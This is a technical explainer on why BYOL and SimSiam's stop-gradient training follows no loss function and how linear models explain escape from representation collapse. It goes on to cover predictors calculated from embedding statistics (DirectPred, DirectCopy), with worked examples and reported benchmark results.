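In the BYOL paper, Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL's training is not gradient descent on any function of the online and target weights. If they are right, BYOL has no hidden loss, so there is no point in asking whether collapse minimises it. A proof appeared in 2025, but a rule for updating weights can still make steady progress by another measure even if it follows no loss.

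### When an update rule is a gradient

A loss over two weights, w and p, is like a landscape in which each pair of weights has a height. The gradient consists of two slopes, g_w in the w direction and g_p in the p direction, and these slopes are not independent of each other. The rate at which g_w changes with p has to equal the rate at which g_p changes with w, since both are the same second derivative of the height, taken in a different order:

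∂g_w/∂p = ∂g_p/∂w

An update rule can therefore be the gradient of a smooth loss only if its cross-derivatives match everywhere, for every pair of weights in the network.

The test also works in reverse. As Surace, Pfister and colleagues explain in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018), if the cross-derivatives match throughout a region without holes, adding up the slopes along a path from a fixed starting point recovers the loss. Any path gives the same result, just as all routes between two points on a hill gain the same height.

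### A model with two weights

The smallest model of BYOL or SimSiam has one encoder weight and one predictor weight. Let x and y be two views of an input, each a single number that averages zero over the data. Both views have variance a, and their covariance is c, with a > c > 0, so they share some information but are not identical. The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The prediction is pwx, the target is wy, and half the average squared error is

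L = ½ E[(pwx − wy)²] = w²(ap² − 2cp + a)/2

Collapse means w = 0, which gives L = 0.

Without a stop-gradient, training always ends there. The slope of L in the w direction is w times the bracket, and the bracket equals

a(p − c/a)² + (a² − c²)/a

This is always positive because a is greater than c. Whatever the predictor does, w shrinks towards zero at least exponentially fast. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for linear encoders and predictors of any size trained with weight decay. Tian and colleagues had proved it earlier under stronger assumptions.

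With a stop-gradient on the target wy, the components of the update become

g_w = pw(pa − c)

g_p = w²(pa − c)

and training moves each weight against its component. The predictor's component is the same as before. The encoder's component has lost the term w(a − cp), which came from the effect of w on the target. The cross-derivatives are now

∂g_w/∂p = w(2pa − c)

∂g_p/∂w = 2w(pa − c)

The two cross-derivatives differ by wc. Since c is positive, this difference is zero only when the encoder has already collapsed (w = 0), so no loss has these updates as its gradient. Adding weight decay doesn't make the cross-derivatives match, because it adds a multiple of w to the first component and a multiple of p to the second, which leaves both cross-derivatives unchanged. Giving the encoder and predictor different fixed learning rates doesn't make them match either.

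Suppose, for example, that a = 1, c = 0.8 and the updates do follow a loss. Adding up the slopes along any path from w = 1, p = 0 to w = 2, p = 1 should then give the change in that loss. Raising w first and then p gives −1.2. Raising p first gives −0.3, and then raising w gives +0.3, for a total of zero. The loss at the end point would have to be both 1.2 lower than at the start and equal to it, so no such loss exists.

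### A quantity that never increases

Consider a different quantity:

V = (ap − c)²/2

It measures how far the predictor is from its best value, which is p = c/a. With very small steps, the stop-gradient rule changes p at the rate −w²(pa − c), so V changes at the rate

dV/dt = a(ap − c) · dp/dt = −aw²(ap − c)²

This rate of change is never positive, and it is negative whenever either weight is moving, so training can't cycle. A quantity that decreases in this way is called a Lyapunov function.

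The next table compares the two rules from the same starting point, again with a = 1, c = 0.8 and very small steps.

| | Start | End, with stop-gradient | End, with full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weight w | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Predictor weight p | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Original loss L | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| V = (ap − c)²/2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.12 |

With the stop-gradient, V falls to zero while the encoder ends up larger. The original loss L ends 70% higher than it began, so someone watching only L would think training had gone wrong.

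But V also falls under the full gradient, even though that rule collapses the encoder. Both rules update p in the same way for given weights, and V depends only on the predictor, so its value doesn't distinguish a healthy encoder from a collapsed one. V's existence shows that a rule without a loss can still consistently reduce some quantity, but it doesn't explain why w avoids collapse.

There is also a sense in which the stop-gradient rule does follow a gradient after all. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that if a rule steadily lowers some quantity, its updates equal the negative gradient of that quantity multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix (one that can stretch and tilt a direction but never turn it by 90 degrees or more). For the two-weight model, the gradient of V is (0, a(ap − c)), and one suitable matrix is

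(1/a) × [ p² + k, pw ; pw, w² ]

for any positive k, with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying the two gives exactly g_w and g_p. The matrix is positive definite as long as w is not zero.

Such a matrix defines distances between settings of the weights, and here that definition changes from point to point. The direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is defined. Surace and colleagues compare this to a hiker who reads the steepest route off a stretched map and sets out in the wrong direction. They also warn that if distance can be defined freely, many different rules count as gradient descent on the same function, so little can be predicted from that description. The claim that SimSiam has no loss is about ordinary gradients, which use the usual fixed definition of distance. This is the useful sense of the claim, because a freely chosen definition could make up for whatever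 the loss leaves out.

Progress functions also exist for larger models. Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, study a stop-gradient rule in which the encoders can be almost any function and the predictor is linear and always optimal. A penalty of strength λ applies to the size of the predictor and of the embeddings. The updates are generally not a gradient, but the following function never increases:

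ℒ = ⅓ Tr[(N + λI)³] − ½ Tr[Σ²]

Here N measures how large the embeddings of the two views are in each direction, Σ measures how strongly the embeddings of one view correlate with those of the other, I is the identity matrix, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. Arbel and colleagues use this function to prove that, under some conditions on the data, training converges from any starting point. They also prove that the fully collapsed encoder is one of the stable points it can converge to. The convergence proof covers the stop-gradient but not the moving average.

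*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another such function for a variant of Tang and colleagues' linear method in which the prediction also depends on the agent's action. Under the paper's assumptions, the function guarantees that training converges to a point where the updates stop.

### The proof of BYOL's conjecture

Ponce and colleagues apply the cross-derivative test to general networks and prove that the stop-gradient updates are not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function. The proof assumes a squared-distance loss with weight decay, and smooth encoder and predictor networks that end in a linear layer and do not output zero for every input and every setting of the weights. Here, "in general" means that some special data might be exceptions, but an arbitrarily small change to the data removes the exception.

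When they subtract one cross-derivative from the other, most terms cancel. The average over pairs of views of a single product remains:

E[ J_θ f(y)ᵀ J_ψ g(f(x)) ]

The first factor measures how the embedding of the target view y changes with the encoder's weights θ, and the second measures how the prediction from x changes with the predictor's weights ψ. In the two-weight model, these factors are y and wx, and their average product is wc, the mismatch found above.

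Ponce and colleagues then show that this product cannot be zero for every pair of views and every setting of the weights. If its average over a particular dataset is still zero, they mix in a small share of pairs similar to one for which the product isn't zero. This moves the average away from zero, so the updates fail the test. For a linear encoder with matrix A, the average is exactly zero only if A E[xyᵀ] = 0, meaning that the encoder discards everything the two views have in common.

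The assumptions don't quite match the methods used in practice. BYOL and SimSiam normalise the vectors they compare, so the last step is not linear, and BYOL's networks contain ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. Ponce and colleagues say that normalisation doesn't change their conclusions, but the proof that the updates follow no loss function is for networks without it. That proof also gives the target the same weights as the encoder, as in SimSiam, whereas BYOL's conjecture treats the target weights as separate variables.

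The same test closes that last gap. BYOL's moving average pulls the target weights towards the online encoder without using the predictor's weights, so the target's update has a zero derivative with respect to the predictor. The predictor's update does depend on the target, because the target appears in its error. If the two-weight model has a separate target weight v, the predictor's component is w(apw − cv). Its derivative with respect to v is −cw, while the derivative of the target's update with respect to p is 0, so the two match only if w is zero. The argument doesn't require a linear last layer or a squared-distance loss, so the conjecture seems to hold for BYOL as people run it in practice.

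Ponce and colleagues also show that if the stop-gradient or moving-average rule converges, the end point is in general not a minimum of the original loss, and therefore not a collapsed solution with zero error. In the two-weight model, the stop-gradient rule comes to rest at p = c/a for any w, but the full gradient there still has the component w(a² − c²)/a. Moving towards collapse would still lower the original loss, but the stop-gradient removes the part of the gradient that would move the weights that way.

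This result does not guarantee that training avoids collapse. The state w = 0 is also a resting point of the stop-gradient rule, and some of the linear networks that Ponce and colleagues simulated converged to zero. The result also does not establish whether training converges.

### A video encoder that did not settle

Ponce and colleagues tested convergence on real data using the code of V-JEPA, a method that trains a video encoder by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip. They trained one version with a plain stop-gradient and another with V-JEPA's moving-average target. Training used two collections of short action videos, Kinetics710 and SSv2, and ran for 300,000 steps with batches of 1,024. They tracked the loss, the size of each weight update, and the accuracy of a classifier trained with labels to recognise the actions from the embeddings.

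In both versions, the loss reached its lowest value early in training, so neither version minimised it. The weights did not settle either, since their changes did not shrink towards zero. Accuracy rose at first in both versions, then fell with the plain stop-gradient and levelled off at a higher value with the moving average.

The rise in accuracy without a matching fall in the loss fits the theory well. The unsettled weights are harder to interpret, because Ponce and colleagues replaced V-JEPA's usual, gradually decreasing learning rate with a fixed rate of 0.0001. Each training step uses a random batch, so at a fixed rate the weights would probably keep moving even under ordinary gradient descent on a loss. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that neural networks need not converge in weight space, although some properties of what they learn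 can still stabilise. Under BYOL's own schedule, the weights stop mainly because the steps shrink to zero, whether or not the weights have reached a resting point of the update rule.

The experiment also used absolute differences in its loss, while the proof that the updates follow no loss function assumes squared differences. The late fall in accuracy is not enough on its own to show collapse.

The theorem about end points therefore covers an idealised case, in which the network has stopped changing even though training continues. The video encoder never reached that point, and its accuracy depended on when training stopped and which kind of target it used.

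### Temporal-difference learning and adversarial networks

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, had a successful update rule with no loss function long before BYOL. Grill and colleagues say that field inspired BYOL's slow-moving target network. The rule, temporal-difference learning, dates from 1988. It estimates the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the rule moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

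In temporal difference learning, the target contains the network's own estimate of the next state's value, but the update rule treats it as a constant, as a stop-gradient does. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) notes that the update therefore leaves out one term of the gradient, and that what remains is not the gradient of any loss. Each update can instead be seen as a step on a loss whose target changes at every step, and the same is true of SimSiam.

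Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why the rule still works when the value estimate is linear in its weights θ. On average, the update is −B(θ − θ*), where θ* is the solution and B is a matrix. When B is not symmetric, the update fails the cross-derivative test. But any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, (B + Bᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (B − Bᵀ)/2. The symmetric part gives the gradient of a bowl-shaped function with its lowest point at θ*. The antisymmetric part pushes at right angles to the line from θ to θ*, so it doesn't affect the approach to θ*. Liu and Olshevsky can therefore reuse convergence proofs for gradient descent almost unchanged.

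This reassurance applies only to linear estimates. With nonlinear estimates, such as those of a neural network, temporal-difference learning can diverge. Similarly, in SimSiam, a progress function for a linear model, or for an idealised model with a perfect predictor, doesn't automatically carry over to a deep network.

Grill and colleagues compared BYOL with generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead. In a GAN, a generator produces fake images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each network minimises its own loss, and there is no single loss that both minimise. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) analyses such systems by splitting the matrix of derivatives of the updates into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, as above. Training is gradient descent on one function if the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere.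 If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the updates conserve a quantity, and the parameters can circle forever.

In a simple example of circling, one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to minimise −xy. When both take very small gradient steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The point (x, y) then circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) and never gets closer to it, because x² + y² stays constant.

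Balduzzi and colleagues' argument that progress can't be measured without a single objective holds for this game, but not for every rule without a loss. In the two-weight model, the stop-gradient adds a rotating component, since the antisymmetric part of the derivative matrix has entries wc/2 and −wc/2. But the weights never circle, because V falls whenever they move.

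## How do the encoder and predictor escape the collapsed state?

The quantity V in the two-weight model falls whether the encoder grows or collapses, so we can't use it to explain why the encoder grows. Tian and colleagues offered an explanation in 2021 for a version of BYOL in which the encoder, the predictor and the target network are all matrices. They followed the embedding one direction at a time and found that the encoder and the predictor make each other grow, as long as both start large enough. With weight decay, a direction that starts too small shrinks to nothing, even with the predictor and the stop-gradient.

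### Three coupled equations

In this model, the encoder multiplies a view by a matrix W, the predictor multiplies the result by W_p, and the target network multiplies the other view by W_a. Two matrices describe the data. X is the covariance across images of each image's average view, so it captures what an image's views have in common. X′ is the average covariance of an image's views around their average, so it captures the variation that the random alterations add.

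With very small steps and large batches, training on the squared error with a stop-gradient follows three equations:

dW_p/dt = αGWᵀ − ηW_p

dW/dt = W_pᵀG − ηW

dW_a/dt = β(W − W_a)

where G = W_aX − W_pW(X + X′)

G measures how strongly the error (target minus prediction) correlates with the input. The settings are α, the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's; η, the weight decay; and β, the speed at which the moving-average target follows the encoder. In SimSiam, W_a always equals W, so the third equation is unnecessary.

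The first two equations share the matrix G, and this ties the encoder to the predictor. Multiply the first by W_pᵀ/α on the left and the second by Wᵀ on the right, and both then contain the same term, W_pᵀGWᵀ. Subtracting one from the other removes it, and what remains integrates to a balancing law:

WWᵀ = W_pᵀW_p/α + e^(−2ηt)C

C is a matrix that depends only on the starting weights. Weight decay makes the last term fade, so the encoder's size in each direction comes to match the predictor's, up to the factor α. The predictor therefore can't learn to match the target while the encoder shrinks toward zero. Likewise, if the predictor shrinks to zero, so does the encoder.

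### The encoder without a stop-gradient

If the gradient also flows into the target, SimSiam's encoder equation becomes

dW/dt = −(W_pᵀW_p + I)WX′ − (W_p − I)ᵀ(W_p − I)WX − ηW

Every term on the right pulls W towards zero. Tian and colleagues prove that W reaches zero as long as the combined pull does not fade to zero. Weight decay guarantees this, because the last term alone shrinks W at the rate η.

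Ponce and colleagues have a shorter proof, which also covers views that come from two different distributions. Writing x and y for the two views, they show that

d/dt ½‖W‖² = −E‖W_pWx − Wy‖² − η‖W‖²

The first term on the right is the prediction error itself, so the worse the network's predictions are, the faster the encoder shrinks.

Removing the predictor has a similar effect even if the stop-gradient stays. With W_p = I and W_a = W, the encoder follows dW/dt = −WX′ − ηW. The first term shrinks the weights toward zero in every direction that the alterations disturb, and weight decay does the same in the remaining directions.

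*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* finds the same role for the stop-gradient in a model with no encoder, where the embeddings of images and class labels are free vectors and a fraction r of the images fits every class equally well. Without a stop-gradient, the label embeddings must coincide at every resting point, however small r is. With a stop-gradient and a linear predictor, they can remain apart in directions where the square of the predictor's matrix equals 1 − r and the average label embedding is zero. For r = 0.1, the predictor scales these directions by about 0.95. The proof shows that useful resting points exist, but not that training finds them, and the paper notes that rare collapses can still occur in long runs.

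### From matrices to single modes

The three equations are too tangled to solve in general, so Tian and colleagues make three assumptions.

1. The target is always a scaled copy of the encoder, W_a = τW. Here τ is the target's size relative to the encoder's, not BYOL's decay rate.
2. The data vary equally in every direction, and so do the alterations: X = I and X′ = σ²I.
3. The predictor is a symmetric matrix.

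The first assumption holds fairly well in simulations of the linear model, where the correlation between W_a and W stayed around 0.9 even with a slow moving average and strong weight decay. The second is false for photographs, because their pixels are strongly correlated. The third has some support, since with weight decay and the other two assumptions, the predictor's only fixed point for a given encoder is symmetric.

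Under these assumptions, F = WWᵀ is the correlation matrix of the embeddings that enter the predictor. Its eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings spread, and its eigenvalues measure the spread along each. The predictor also has eigenvectors, the directions it stretches or shrinks without turning. At the start of training, the two sets of eigenvectors are unrelated.

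Two symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors exactly when the order of multiplication makes no difference, so M = FW_p − W_pF measures how far F and W_p are from alignment. Tian and colleagues derive

dM/dt = −(KM + MK)

K = (1 + σ²)(αF/2 + W_p²) − τW_p + (3/2)ηI

If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number k, the misalignment shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2kt). The predictor then comes to act separately on each of the embedding's own directions. The condition on K can fail, though, and this matters for the role of the moving average.

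Once the two matrices share their eigenvectors, each direction evolves on its own. Such a direction is a mode. Mode j has a predictor eigenvalue p_j, an embedding eigenvalue s_j and a target scale τ. To derive its equations, replace every matrix with a number, with s_j = w² for an encoder weight w. Then G = w[τ − (1 + σ²)p_j], and the rules for W_p and W become

dp_j/dt = αs_j[τ − (1 + σ²)p_j] − ηp_j

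ds_j/dt = 2p_js_j[τ − (1 + σ²)p_j] − 2ηs_j

The target equation, with W_a = τW, becomes

dτ/dt = β(1 − τ) − (τ/2s_j) ds_j/dt

These equations extend the two-weight model by adding weight decay, a separate predictor speed and a lagging target. They use a variance of 1 + σ² and a covariance of 1.

### A worked example

Take a SimSiam-like target with τ = 1, an augmentation variance σ² of 0.25, a weight decay of 0.1 and equal learning rates (α = 1). By the balancing law, weight decay brings every mode towards the curve s = p². On that curve, one equation is enough:

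dp/dt = p²(1 − 1.25p) − 0.1p

The first term is the growth from learning, and the second is weight decay. Comparing their sizes at four values of p shows how training proceeds from each value.

| Predictor p | Growth | Weight decay | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0088 | 0.0100 | −0.0013 |
| 0.15 | 0.0183 | 0.0150 | +0.0033 |
| 0.40 | 0.0800 | 0.0400 | +0.0400 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.0800 | −0.0800 |

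Near zero, growth is proportional to p², because the encoder and the predictor each grow at a rate proportional to both the other's size and the target's. Weight decay is proportional to p. Halving a small p therefore cuts growth to about a quarter but weight decay only to half, so below some size weight decay exceeds growth.

The net change is zero at p = 0 and wherever 1.25p² − p + 0.1 = 0, which gives p = 0.117 and p = 0.683. A mode that starts at 0.10 shrinks to zero. One that starts at 0.15 grows until it reaches 0.683, where its embedding eigenvalue s is 0.47. The point at 0.117 is a resting point too, but an unstable one, since the slightest push sends the mode up or down. For other settings, the two nonzero resting points are

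p = [τ ± √(τ² − 4η(1 + σ²))] / 2(1 + σ²)

Collapse is therefore a stable outcome in this model, with its own basin of attraction. The predictor and the stop-gradient add a second stable outcome without removing the first, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Each mode has its own starting point, so some directions of an embedding can shrink to zero while others grow, which is dimensional collapse.

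The weight decay here is deliberately strong. Tian and colleagues' conversion gives η of about 0.013 for their STL-10 experiments, which would put the threshold near p = 0.014. We can infer little about a real BYOL network from that number, because the network normalises its outputs, so only the relative sizes of its modes affect the loss.

### Is the collapsed state unstable?

Grill and colleagues had guessed that BYOL's collapsed states are unstable. In the one-mode equations, whether this is true depends on weight decay. Without it, any state with s = 0 is at rest, whatever p is. In the example above, a tiny nonzero s changes at the rate 2ps(1 − 1.25p), so it grows when p is between 0 and 0.8. Collapsed states in that range are therefore unstable, but those with p below 0 or above 0.8 are not. With weight decay on both the encoder and the predictor, p decays toward zero while s is near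 zero, and the only remaining collapsed resting point, p = s = 0, is stable.

De Melo Costa and colleagues study this first stage of escape with the predictor held fixed and without assuming that the data vary equally in all directions. In their analysis, a mode of the encoder grows if its drive exceeds its decay. In the notation used here, the drive is p and the decay is (1 + σ²)p² + η. With no weight decay, shrinking the predictor always improves the ratio of drive to decay, because halving p halves the drive and quarters the decay. Weight decay on the encoder sets a lower limit on p. In the worked example, the encoder escapes only if p lies between 0.117 and 0.683. These limits are the same as the two resting points because both pairs of values solve the same quadratic equation.

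They also prove that the predictor barely changes while the encoder is near zero, so the criterion still applies when the two train together. The proof assumes no weight decay on the predictor, because weight decay would shrink the predictor during that period. Their runs used a very weak weight decay of 0.00001.

De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the criterion by training 804 linear models on three tabular datasets. Among models given most of the input, increasing the predictor's starting scale from low to high reduced a normalised accuracy score from 0.87 to 0.59. The number of modes the criterion predicted would escape correlated with the number of dimensions the embeddings used, at about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third. The criterion is only a prediction for deep networks.

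### Weight decay

Weight decay makes the collapsed basin larger. For τ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and starting points on the curve s = p², the two resting points move as follows.

| Weight decay η | Modes collapse if p starts below | Other modes end at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.746 |
| 0.10 | 0.117 | 0.683 |
| 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Above 0.20 | Any value | – |

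When weight decay reaches 0.20, the two resting points merge, and above that value every mode collapses. The general limit is τ²/(4(1 + σ²)), so with stronger augmentation, modes collapse at a lower weight decay.

On the other hand, weight decay keeps the final value of s from depending on the starting weights. Without it, p still settles at 1/(1 + σ²) if the mode survives, and so correctly reflects how much the alterations disturb that direction. But s, which describes the encoder, the part that engineers keep, settles at a value set by the starting weights. With weight decay, s must end at p²/α, so the encoder also reflects how much the alterations disturb that direction. Weight decay also adds a positive term to K, which helps alignment.

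### Predictor speed

A fast predictor can prevent a mode from collapsing. Suppose there is no weight decay and a mode starts with predictor eigenvalue p = −0.5 and s = 0.1. Negative starting values of p are common because random initial weights give the predictor many negative eigenvalues. By the balancing law, s − p²/α stays constant. With α = 1, the constant is −0.15, so s reaches zero as p rises to −0.39, and the mode collapses permanently. With α = 4, the constant is +0.0375, and s can't fall below that. This lets p pass through zero and climb to 0.8, while s recovers to 0.20.

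The same law implies that the encoder grows much less when the predictor learns faster (larger α). A mode that starts at p = 0.2 and s = 0.1 ends at s = 0.70 if α = 1, 0.16 if α = 10, and 0.11 if α = 100.

Tian and colleagues list easier alignment as another advantage of a faster predictor, since α multiplies F in the formula for K. This can only help early in training, because once a mode is on the curve s = p²/α, the product αs equals p² and α cancels out.

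### The moving average

The case for the moving average rests on alignment. In the slides for their conference talk, Tian and colleagues write the condition for one mode as

p[τ − (1 + σ²)p] < ½[α(1 + σ²)s + 3η]

Without a moving average, τ is 1. For small p, the left side of the condition is about p and the term with s on the right side is of order p², so only weight decay can keep the condition true. With σ² = 0.25 and a weight decay of 0.05, the condition fails for p between 0.09 and 0.44. A mode that starts small has to cross this range as it grows, and while it does, small misalignments can grow instead of dying out.

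A moving-average target lags behind a growing encoder, so τ is below 1 and the left side of the condition is smaller. If the target is 60% of the encoder's size, for instance, the condition holds for every p, and the mode moves toward a size of 0.37. As growth slows, the target catches up, τ rises to 1, and the size the mode moves toward rises to 0.75. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum.

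It has two drawbacks. A slow target slows training, and a small target enlarges the collapsed basin. In the same example, the threshold rises from 0.054 at τ = 1 to 0.107 at τ = 0.6.

De Melo Costa and colleagues get a different result for the speed of the moving average. In their analysis, which holds the predictor fixed, the speed affects how long a mode takes to escape but not whether it escapes. With p = 0.3 and the settings of the worked example, the encoder near zero grows at a rate of 0.088 if the target follows it instantly and 0.026 if β is 0.1. They point out that a target strictly proportional to the encoder corresponds to an instantly responding average. Tian and colleagues let τ vary, which makes the assumption of proportionality exact for a single mode, but their threshold formula treats τ as constant.

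The two results are compatible if the predictor is shrinking. When escape takes three times as long, weight decay shrinks the predictor for three times as long, and a mode that would have escaped in time may no longer escape. A low τ is also temporary unless the encoder keeps growing.

### Tests on a ResNet-18

To check for alignment in their BYOL runs on STL-10, Tian and colleagues measured the angle between each eigenvector of F and the predictor's output for it. A perfectly aligned predictor with positive eigenvalues would leave the direction unchanged. The angles shrank steadily over training, whether or not they forced the predictor to be symmetric. The unconstrained predictor also became more symmetric. Some eigenvalues of F grew while others fell towards zero, as the theory would predict if modes had started on both sides of the threshold.

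This is good evidence that the linear model describes something real, since the network was deep and nonlinear and the images violated the second assumption. It doesn't show that alignment prevents collapse, because healthy training could produce alignment and avoid collapse without one causing the other.

The experiments with symmetric predictors test the theory more strictly, because it predicts when they will fail. All the runs in the next table used a linear predictor and no moving average.

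| Weight decay applied to | Symmetric predictor | Ordinary predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| Neither | 43.0% | 71.4% |
| Predictor only | 71.1% | 71.3% |

The symmetric predictor fails in the first row, as the alignment condition suggests, but it reached 75.1% with a moving average. The last row confirms another prediction: applying weight decay only to the predictor makes p grow more slowly than s, so the condition is easier to satisfy without a moving average, and accuracy rises from 43.0% to 71.1%. Making the predictor learn faster than the encoder also kept the symmetric version from failing, both on STL-10 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. On ImageNet, making SimSiam's linear predictor symmetric cut its accuracy from 68.1% to chance.

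Two results fit the theory less well. Weight decay on both networks should help alignment, yet the symmetric predictor did slightly worse with it than with no weight decay. The larger basin of collapse might explain this, but the accuracies aren't enough to tell. The bigger gap is that an ordinary predictor does well without a moving average in every row of the right-hand column. The theory doesn't explain why, because its equations assume a symmetric predictor, which people rarely use. Tian and colleagues left the asymmetric case to future work.

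Weight decay also mattered less than the one-mode equations might suggest. With a moving average and an ordinary linear predictor, accuracy was 74.5% with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

### Dropping the assumptions

Ponce and colleagues keep the linear networks and the weight decay but drop all three simplifying assumptions, so the data can vary unevenly, the predictor can be any matrix, and the target doesn't have to be a scaled copy of the encoder. The balancing law still holds. They also show that useful resting points exist for almost any data if the weight decay is small enough.

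Those resting points form continuous families. Rotating the embedding and the predictor together changes none of the errors, so every rotated copy of a resting point is also a resting point. In the simplest case, with inputs that are single numbers and two-dimensional embeddings, the encoder is a vector in the plane and the families are two circles around the origin. For the data in the worked example, their radii are 0.117 and 0.683. Ponce and colleagues find that the inner circle is unstable and the outer one stable. The origin, where everything has collapsed, is also stable.

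The paper states that, for general inputs, the resting points are asymptotically stable except for special data. This would mean that training that starts near a resting point converges to that same point. The proof does not establish this, because a slightly rotated copy of a resting point is also a resting point, and training that starts there never moves to the original. In the linearised equations, that rotation has a growth rate of exactly zero. The proof excludes zero growth rates on the grounds that typical data should not produce them, but rotation produces one for all data. At best, training that starts near a family of rotated copies converges to some point in that family.

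Some families fail even this weaker test. Unstable nonzero resting points can occur when inputs have more than one dimension, although Ponce and colleagues write that they never do. For example, with two independent input directions, one mode can rest at 0.683 and the other at 0.117, but a small push on the second mode grows at a rate of about 0.08. The example doesn't depend on special data, since slightly different variances in the two directions would shift these values without making the growth rate negative. The proposition therefore doesn't guarantee that training will stay near a useful solution once it gets there.

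Ponce and colleagues simulated how often training succeeds when the inputs are single numbers. They ran 10,000 trials with random data statistics, weight decay and starting weights, and every trial converged. With a moving average, 92.8% reached the outer circle, compared with 82.0% with a plain stop-gradient. The rest collapsed to zero, and none ended on the inner circle.

These percentages probably don't cover all the random draws. A nonzero resting point exists only if the squared covariance of the two views is at least four times the product of a view's variance and the weight decay. For the ranges that Ponce and colleagues give, only about 48% of draws meet this condition, and the rest must collapse. The percentages make sense if they cover only trials in which a useful solution existed, which would mean that between 7% and 18% of those trials collapsed anyway.

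The moving average did better here than a plain stop-gradient, even though a small target enlarges the basin of collapse. This may be because a lagging target also slows a collapse. When the encoder shrinks, its moving average still includes larger weights from earlier steps, so τ rises above 1. This lowers the threshold for escaping collapse and can let the encoder recover.

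## Can the predictor be calculated instead of trained?

In the linear model, training with weight decay turns the predictor into a function of the embeddings' correlation matrix F, so the predictor could be calculated from the embeddings instead of trained. Tian and colleagues tested this with a method called DirectPred, which matched BYOL's standard predictor on ImageNet.

### DirectPred

Each training step runs as follows.

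1. Pass a batch of views through the encoder and projector, and average f fᵀ over the resulting embeddings f.
2. Mix the result into a running estimate: F ← ρF + (1 − ρ) × (batch average). With ρ = 0.3, the newest batch counts for 70%.
3. Decompose F into eigenvectors, the columns of a matrix U, and eigenvalues s_j.
4. Set the predictor's eigenvalues to p_j = √s_j + ε max_i s_i, where ε is a small constant, and build the predictor W_p = U diag(p_j) Uᵀ.
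5. Compute BYOL's loss with this predictor, update only the encoder and projector by gradient descent, and move the target as usual.

In the linear model, the predictor's eigenspace aligns with F's, so the formula uses F's eigenvectors. Weight decay turns the balancing law into s = p²/α, so the formula takes a square root. A calculated predictor also avoids the negative eigenvalues that can make modes collapse.

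Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and F has eigenvalues 0.81, along (0.8, 0.6), and 0.04, along (−0.6, 0.8). The square roots are 0.9 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the formula adds 0.081 to each, which gives 0.981 and 0.281:

F = [ 0.533, 0.370 ; 0.370, 0.317 ]

W_p = [ 0.729, 0.336 ; 0.336, 0.533 ]

The constant matters mostly for the weak mode. In the one-mode equations with τ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and no weight decay, a mode's eigenvalue s grows at the relative rate 2p(1 − 1.25p). The weak mode's rate is 0.30 without the constant and 0.36 with it. In this model, the regression-optimal predictor, which did badly on STL-10, would have p = 0.8 for both modes, so neither would grow.

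### Results, and a predictor that switches weak modes off

On ImageNet, DirectPred's single calculated matrix did about as well as BYOL's usual two-layer predictor, a trained nonlinear network with a hidden layer of 4,096 units, and better than a trained linear predictor. After 300 epochs with BYOL's recipe, DirectPred scored 72.4%, the two-layer predictor 72.5% and the trained linear predictor 69.9%. After 60 epochs with a one-directional loss and smaller batches, the scores were 64.4%, 64.7% and 59.4%.

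Tian and colleagues also tried subtracting a constant c before taking the square root:

p_j = √max(s_j − c, 0)

In the two-dimensional example, c = 0.05 lowers the strong eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.87 but sets the weak one to zero. The encoder's gradient passes back through the predictor, so a direction with p = 0 gets no learning signal, and weight decay shrinks it. On STL-10, adding a positive constant lowered DirectPred's accuracy from 76.8% to 46.6% (with a standard deviation of 18.4 points over five runs). A small negative c, which raises every eigenvalue, did little harm.

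Accuracy returned to about 75% when gradient descent updated the predictor on every second batch. The one-mode equations suggest why. At p = 0, a trained predictor grows at the rate αsτ, so it recovers as long as the embedding still varies in that direction. The formula instead resets it to zero at every batch. Tian and colleagues think weak modes were trapped at zero this way, though the accuracies alone don't prove it.

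### DirectCopy and the DirectSet family

Decomposing F at every step is expensive for large embeddings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, avoid this by generalising the formula to a family called DirectSet:

W_p = Fᵏ/‖Fᵏ‖ + εI

Here ‖Fᵏ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Fᵏ. DirectPred is essentially the case k = ½. Wang and colleagues call the case k = 1 DirectCopy. Its predictor is a rescaled copy of F plus a constant, so computing it requires no eigendecomposition.

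On ImageNet after 100 epochs, DirectCopy scored 68.8%, a trained linear predictor 68.6% and DirectPred 68.5%, so DirectPred no longer had an advantage over the trained predictor. On the smaller datasets, Wang and colleagues compared four powers after 300 epochs.

| Power k | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| ½ (DirectPred) | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| 1 (DirectCopy) | 82.0% | 89.2% |
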